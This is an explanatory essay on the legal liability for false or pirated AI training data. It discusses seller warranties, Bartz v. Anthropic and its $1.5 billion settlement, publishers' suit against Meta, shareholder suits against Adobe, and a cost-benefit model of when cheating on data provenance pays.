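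A company can certify one model and run another. Customers who download a model can compare its hash with the one in the attestation, but customers of an online service never receive the file. Special chips can sign a statement of which program they are running, and Allen and colleagues describe this as a way to catch companies that run a different program from the one they claim. The service would have to use such chips and let customers check the signed statement.

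## Warranties, lawsuits and the price of a false record

A signed statement about where data came from can't stop a seller from lying, but it records who made the claim, so the buyer can sue if it is false. Whether the risk of a lawsuit makes anyone more careful depends on who ends up paying.

### What a seller's promise is worth

Contracts for data usually contain a warranty and an indemnity. In the warranty, the seller promises that certain facts are true, such as that it has the right to license the files, and the buyer can claim money if they aren't. In the indemnity, the seller promises to cover the buyer's costs if someone else, such as an author, sues over the files. Neither promise binds the author, who never signed the contract and can still sue the buyer for copying the work.

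The National Gallery of Australia had a written warranty from Subhash Kapoor for its stolen Shiva. In February 2014 it filed a fraud suit in New York against him, his gallery and his manager. *Unprecedented*, a post on the blog Chasing Aphrodite, identified no earlier suit like it, although dealers had given standard warranties for nearly all of the hundreds of objects that American museums and collectors had returned. Possible reasons, according to the post, are that collecting the money is hard and that a museum that sues may have to reveal how carefully it checked the object before buying.

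The gallery won because Kapoor, who was in prison in India, did not defend the case. *Shiva Legal Win* (Borland, 2016) reports that the New York court awarded US$8.6 million for a bronze that had cost $5 million. The difference is about what New York's usual 9 percent annual interest would add over eight years. The gallery did not expect to collect any of the award, and the Australian government's insurer, Comcover, rejected a separate claim.

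An indemnity from a small data vendor has the same weakness. Suppose a startup with $2 million in the bank sells an AI developer 50,000 novels and promises to cover any claims. If the novels turn out to be pirated and the claims cost $3,000 each, the developer owes $150 million, and the startup, if it is still in business, can pay just over 1 percent of that. Many commercial contracts also cap what the seller has to pay, often at the price of the deal, though the cap hardly matters when the seller has so little money.

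A seller's bare promise is weak evidence about the data, about as weak as a license tag. A deposit held by a third party is better evidence, because a seller who knows the books are pirated expects to lose it. An insurer covering the buyer would also be risking its own money, so it would have a reason to examine the documents before selling the policy.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

Anthropic made the largest payment so far over AI training data, though no seller had deceived it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), cofounder Ben Mann downloaded Books3 in early 2021, knowing that it was pirated. By July 2022 the company had also taken at least five million books from the pirate site Library Genesis and two million from the Pirate Library Mirror.

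In 2024 Anthropic hired a former Google executive to find a lawful supply of books. He asked major publishers about licenses but let the conversations lapse. Instead, the company bought millions of print books, many of them used, and had contractors cut off the bindings and scan the pages.

Three authors sued in August 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled on each kind of copying separately:

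- Copying books to train a model was fair use, because the purpose was "exceedingly transformative".
- Scanning the print books was fair use, because Anthropic had paid for each copy and only replaced paper with a more convenient file.
- Building a permanent library from pirated copies was not fair use. Anthropic kept these books even after deciding not to train on them.

Under this ruling, if two companies trained the same model on the same novel, only the one that took its copy from a pirate site would owe the author damages. Jewitt and colleagues write that liability "followed provenance".

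A developer that bought pirated novels from a convincing forger would be in a different position from Anthropic but could still be liable, because copyright infringement doesn't require knowledge. Knowledge mainly affects the statutory damages, which in the United States can range from $200 per work for an infringer with no reason to suspect infringement to $150,000 for a willful one.

Anthropic agreed to settle in August 2025, before a trial over the pirated copies. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), dated 20 July, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved a $1.5 billion fund for 482,460 listed works. The fund provides about $3,000 per work, four times the ordinary statutory minimum of $750. Owners had claimed 91.3 percent of the works by April.

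Martínez-Olguín also cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.5 million. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) cites the author Courtney Milan's calculation that this leaves $3,127 per claimed work, which authors and publishers will often split equally. The official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, listed the first payments, about 70 percent of each award, for the week of 23 November.

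Most of the pirated files earned their owners nothing. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies, and the works listed in the settlement come to about 7 percent of that number. Some of the rest were duplicates. The settlement also covered only books that had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, had been registered with the US Copyright Office in time, and came from the two larger pirate libraries. It excluded books that Anthropic took only from Books3.

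### Publishers against Meta

In May 2026 five large publishers and the novelist Scott Turow sued Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They allege that Meta trained its Llama models on more than 267 terabytes of material from pirate sites, hid its internet addresses while downloading, and dropped licensing talks on Zuckerberg's orders (Batliner, 2026, *Major Publishers Challenge AI Training Practices in Landmark Copyright Suit Against Meta*).

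They also accuse Meta of removing copyright management information, such as titles, authors' names and copyright notices, to conceal where the works came from. US law forbids knowingly removing this information, or supplying false information, in order to help or hide infringement. Damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. This ban is the closest thing in US copyright law to a penalty for forging a provenance record, and it would also cover a data seller who puts a false publisher's notice on pirated books.

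Intent will be difficult to prove. Developers routinely strip repeated text out of books before training, and Alsup noted that Anthropic removed headers, footers and page numbers. A script that deletes such boilerplate would also delete copyright pages, so the publishers need evidence that Meta removed them to hide infringement. Meta could also argue that if the training was fair use, there was no infringement to hide. Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that a California judge dismissed another suit accusing Meta of removing this information, though the artist may amend the complaint.

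The publishers have one advantage over the authors who lost to Meta in 2025. The judge in that case said the authors had offered no meaningful evidence that AI writing was diluting the market for their books. The publishers say that Llama produces replacement textbook chapters and full scientific papers, and they already sell licenses for AI training.

### Adobe's statements to investors

A copyright suit is about copying, so a false label can go unpunished if the copying turns out to be lawful. SEIU Pension Plan Master Trust's *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026), filed in April, instead accuses Adobe's officers and directors of misleading investors about the company's training data. In a derivative suit, shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so any damages would go to Adobe, not to authors.

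The complaint quotes Adobe's annual report for 2023, which described its image generator Firefly as "trained on licensed content, such as Adobe Stock, and public domain content". It then points out that Adobe trained SlimLM on SlimPajama, which allegedly contains Books3. But SlimLM is a small text model, and the quoted statements are about Firefly. The pension plan asserts that Adobe developed SlimLM as part of Firefly, but the research paper it quotes doesn't mention Firefly.

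The plan also argues that Adobe made a "tacit admission" by leaving the claim out of its 2026 proxy statement, the document sent to shareholders before a vote. This argument is weak because Adobe's annual report, six weeks earlier, had repeated the claim about licensed and public-domain content. A cautious lawyer might well have cut the claim after authors sued in December 2025, whether or not it was true.

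Another change in wording matters more to anyone trying to hold a company to its statements. The report for 2024 described Firefly's training material as "data Adobe has the rights to use". A company that relied entirely on fair use could defend that description. If investors sue over precise claims, companies have a reason to make vaguer ones.

Shareholders filed a second suit against Adobe's directors and officers on the same theory in June, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Adobe directors, officers sued again by shareholders* (2026). Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* describes a similar suit against Apple's leaders. In August, Adobe asked that the judge hearing the authors' cases also take both shareholder suits, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Adobe seeks to relate recently filed securities derivative suits* (2026). If a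 court accepts the theory, a company could have to pay for a false claim about its data even if the training was lawful.

### When cheating doesn't pay

Suppose a developer saves an amount $g$ on each book by using a pirated copy. Let $p$ be the chance that the owner finds out and makes the developer pay, and $L$ the payment. Cheating loses money on average when

$$pL > g, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{g}{L}$$

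What a developer saves by cheating depends on the cost of the lawful alternative. If Alsup's ruling holds, the developer can buy a used copy and scan it, so the saving is perhaps $20. If the developer needs the publisher's permission, for example because another court disagrees with Alsup, the saving is the license fee. Publishers rarely disclose what they charge per book, so the table uses three invented fees. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of having to pay exceeds the figure in the cell.

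| Saving per book | $L$ = $214 | $L$ = $3,100 | $L$ = $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 (used copy, scanned) | 9.3% | 0.65% | 0.013% |
| $500 (license) | cheating always pays | 16% | 0.33% |
| $2,000 (license) | cheating always pays | 65% | 1.3% |
| $5,000 (license) | cheating always pays | cheating always pays | 3.3% |

The middle column uses the settlement's sum per listed work, and the last uses the statutory maximum. The $214 figure is the $1.5 billion settlement divided by all seven million pirated copies. It is a fairer measure for a developer that takes a whole library without knowing which books qualify, but it is somewhat too low per title because some copies were duplicates.

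The settlement therefore deters a company that could have bought used books, unless its chance of being caught is close to zero. It does much less to protect a market in licenses. At a 5 percent chance of paying, the expected loss on a listed work is $155, far below a $500 license fee. At 50 percent it is $1,550, which is more than a $500 fee but less than a $2,000 one.

Delay weakens the threat further. Anthropic took most of its books in 2021 and 2022, and the first payments were due in late 2026. A company that discounts future payments by 10 percent a year would treat $3,100 due in five years as about $1,925 today. The chance of having to pay it would then need to be at least 26 percent, up from 16 percent, for paying a $500 fee to make financial sense.

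A copyright owner who finds out late may get nothing. Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat* reports that Anthropic is using the three-year limit on copyright claims to fight separate lawsuits by authors who left the settlement. Many US courts start the clock only when the owner discovers the copying, or should have. This helps authors whose books were in a secret dataset, but the two sides can still dispute when those authors should have known.

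A seller of forged data can't lose more in a lawsuit than it owns. If a vendor sells pirated novels for $5 million, moves the money abroad and leaves $100,000 in the company, no damages award will deter it. The buyer could hold a deposit, but it would have to be larger than the price. If the chance of exposure is 50 percent, the buyer would need to hold $10 million to make a $5 million fraud unprofitable, and few honest startups could afford that. Criminal penalties can reach people who have hidden their money, but the antiquities cases are not very encouraging. Kapoor's girlfriend avoided prison after fabricating ownership histories, and so did the man who forged invoices for Sotheby's.

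The buyer usually has money, so it has the stronger reason to check. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a consent letter for 50,000 novels is forged, and a 10 percent chance that the owners would find out and collect $3,100 per book. Its expected loss is

$$0.2 \times 0.1 \times 50{,}000 \times \$3{,}100 = \$3.1 \text{ million}$$

A half-hour call to the publisher is worth the trouble. The developer could also afford a lawyer, a search of the US Copyright Office's records and a comparison with the publisher's files.

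The same reasoning gives little protection to blog posts and forum comments. Their writers almost never register the copyright in the United States, and without timely registration an owner can't claim statutory damages and has to prove an actual loss, which might be a few cents. Liability will therefore make companies check books, music and films long before they check the ordinary web.

### If records become evidence

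Several of these lawsuits began with something the developer had published. An Adobe paper named SlimPajama. According to the pension plan's complaint, authors sued Apple after an Apple paper revealed that much of a model's training data came from RedPajama. Once a case begins, internal records can be even more damaging. Alsup quoted Anthropic messages in which staff were "not so gung ho" about training on pirated books "for legal reasons". Leshchenko (2026) observes in *What Recent Dataset Suits Signal For AI Training Litigation* that plaintiffs increasingly ask where a dataset came from and what records can prove it.

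A company that sees this may decide to record less about its training data. The Adobe and Apple cases show why it would be tempted to, but not how many companies have done so.

Suppose keeping full training logs raises the chance that a copyright owner discovers the use of a work and wins a claim from 5 percent to 40 percent. If the payment is the same either way, keeping logs makes the company's expected loss eight times as large. Keeping logs is cheaper only if a company without them pays more than eight times as much when it loses, such as over $6,000 per work instead of $750. The statutory range is wide enough for this, but courts would have to consistently award the higher amounts against companies without logs.

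Alsup's ruling shows one way courts can penalize missing records. A defendant who claims fair use has to prove it. Anthropic argued that it needed the pirated copies for training, but resisted showing which copies it had trained on and took back a spreadsheet listing the data mixtures behind its models. Alsup wrote that "all deficiencies must be held against Anthropic". A company that kept no record of its purchases would have similar trouble proving it had paid for the books it scanned.

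This only helps an author who already has enough evidence to sue. US courts can also punish a company that destroys documents once it expects a lawsuit, for example by telling the jury to assume the documents were unfavorable. But this penalty doesn't apply to a company that never made a log. Closing that gap takes a rule that makes companies keep the log before any lawsuit, as China requires for data they collect themselves.

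Honest companies have their own reasons to keep logs. A developer that wants to collect on a vendor's indemnity has to show that the disputed books came from that vendor. One that was deceived needs its emails with the supposed publisher to argue for damages near the bottom of the range. If honest companies keep logs and dishonest ones don't, a missing log is itself evidence of dishonesty. Jewitt and colleagues already advise developers to treat undeclared training data as a risk. For now this signal is weak, because more than nine in ten models on Hugging Face don't declare their training data.

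Legislators could give developers more reason to keep logs by limiting damages for those that recorded their sources before training and searched the records when an owner asked. The limit should apply only where the developer had independent confirmation that the license was real, such as a reply from the publisher's own rights department. Otherwise, a company could download a pirate library, log it carefully and pay low, predictable damages.
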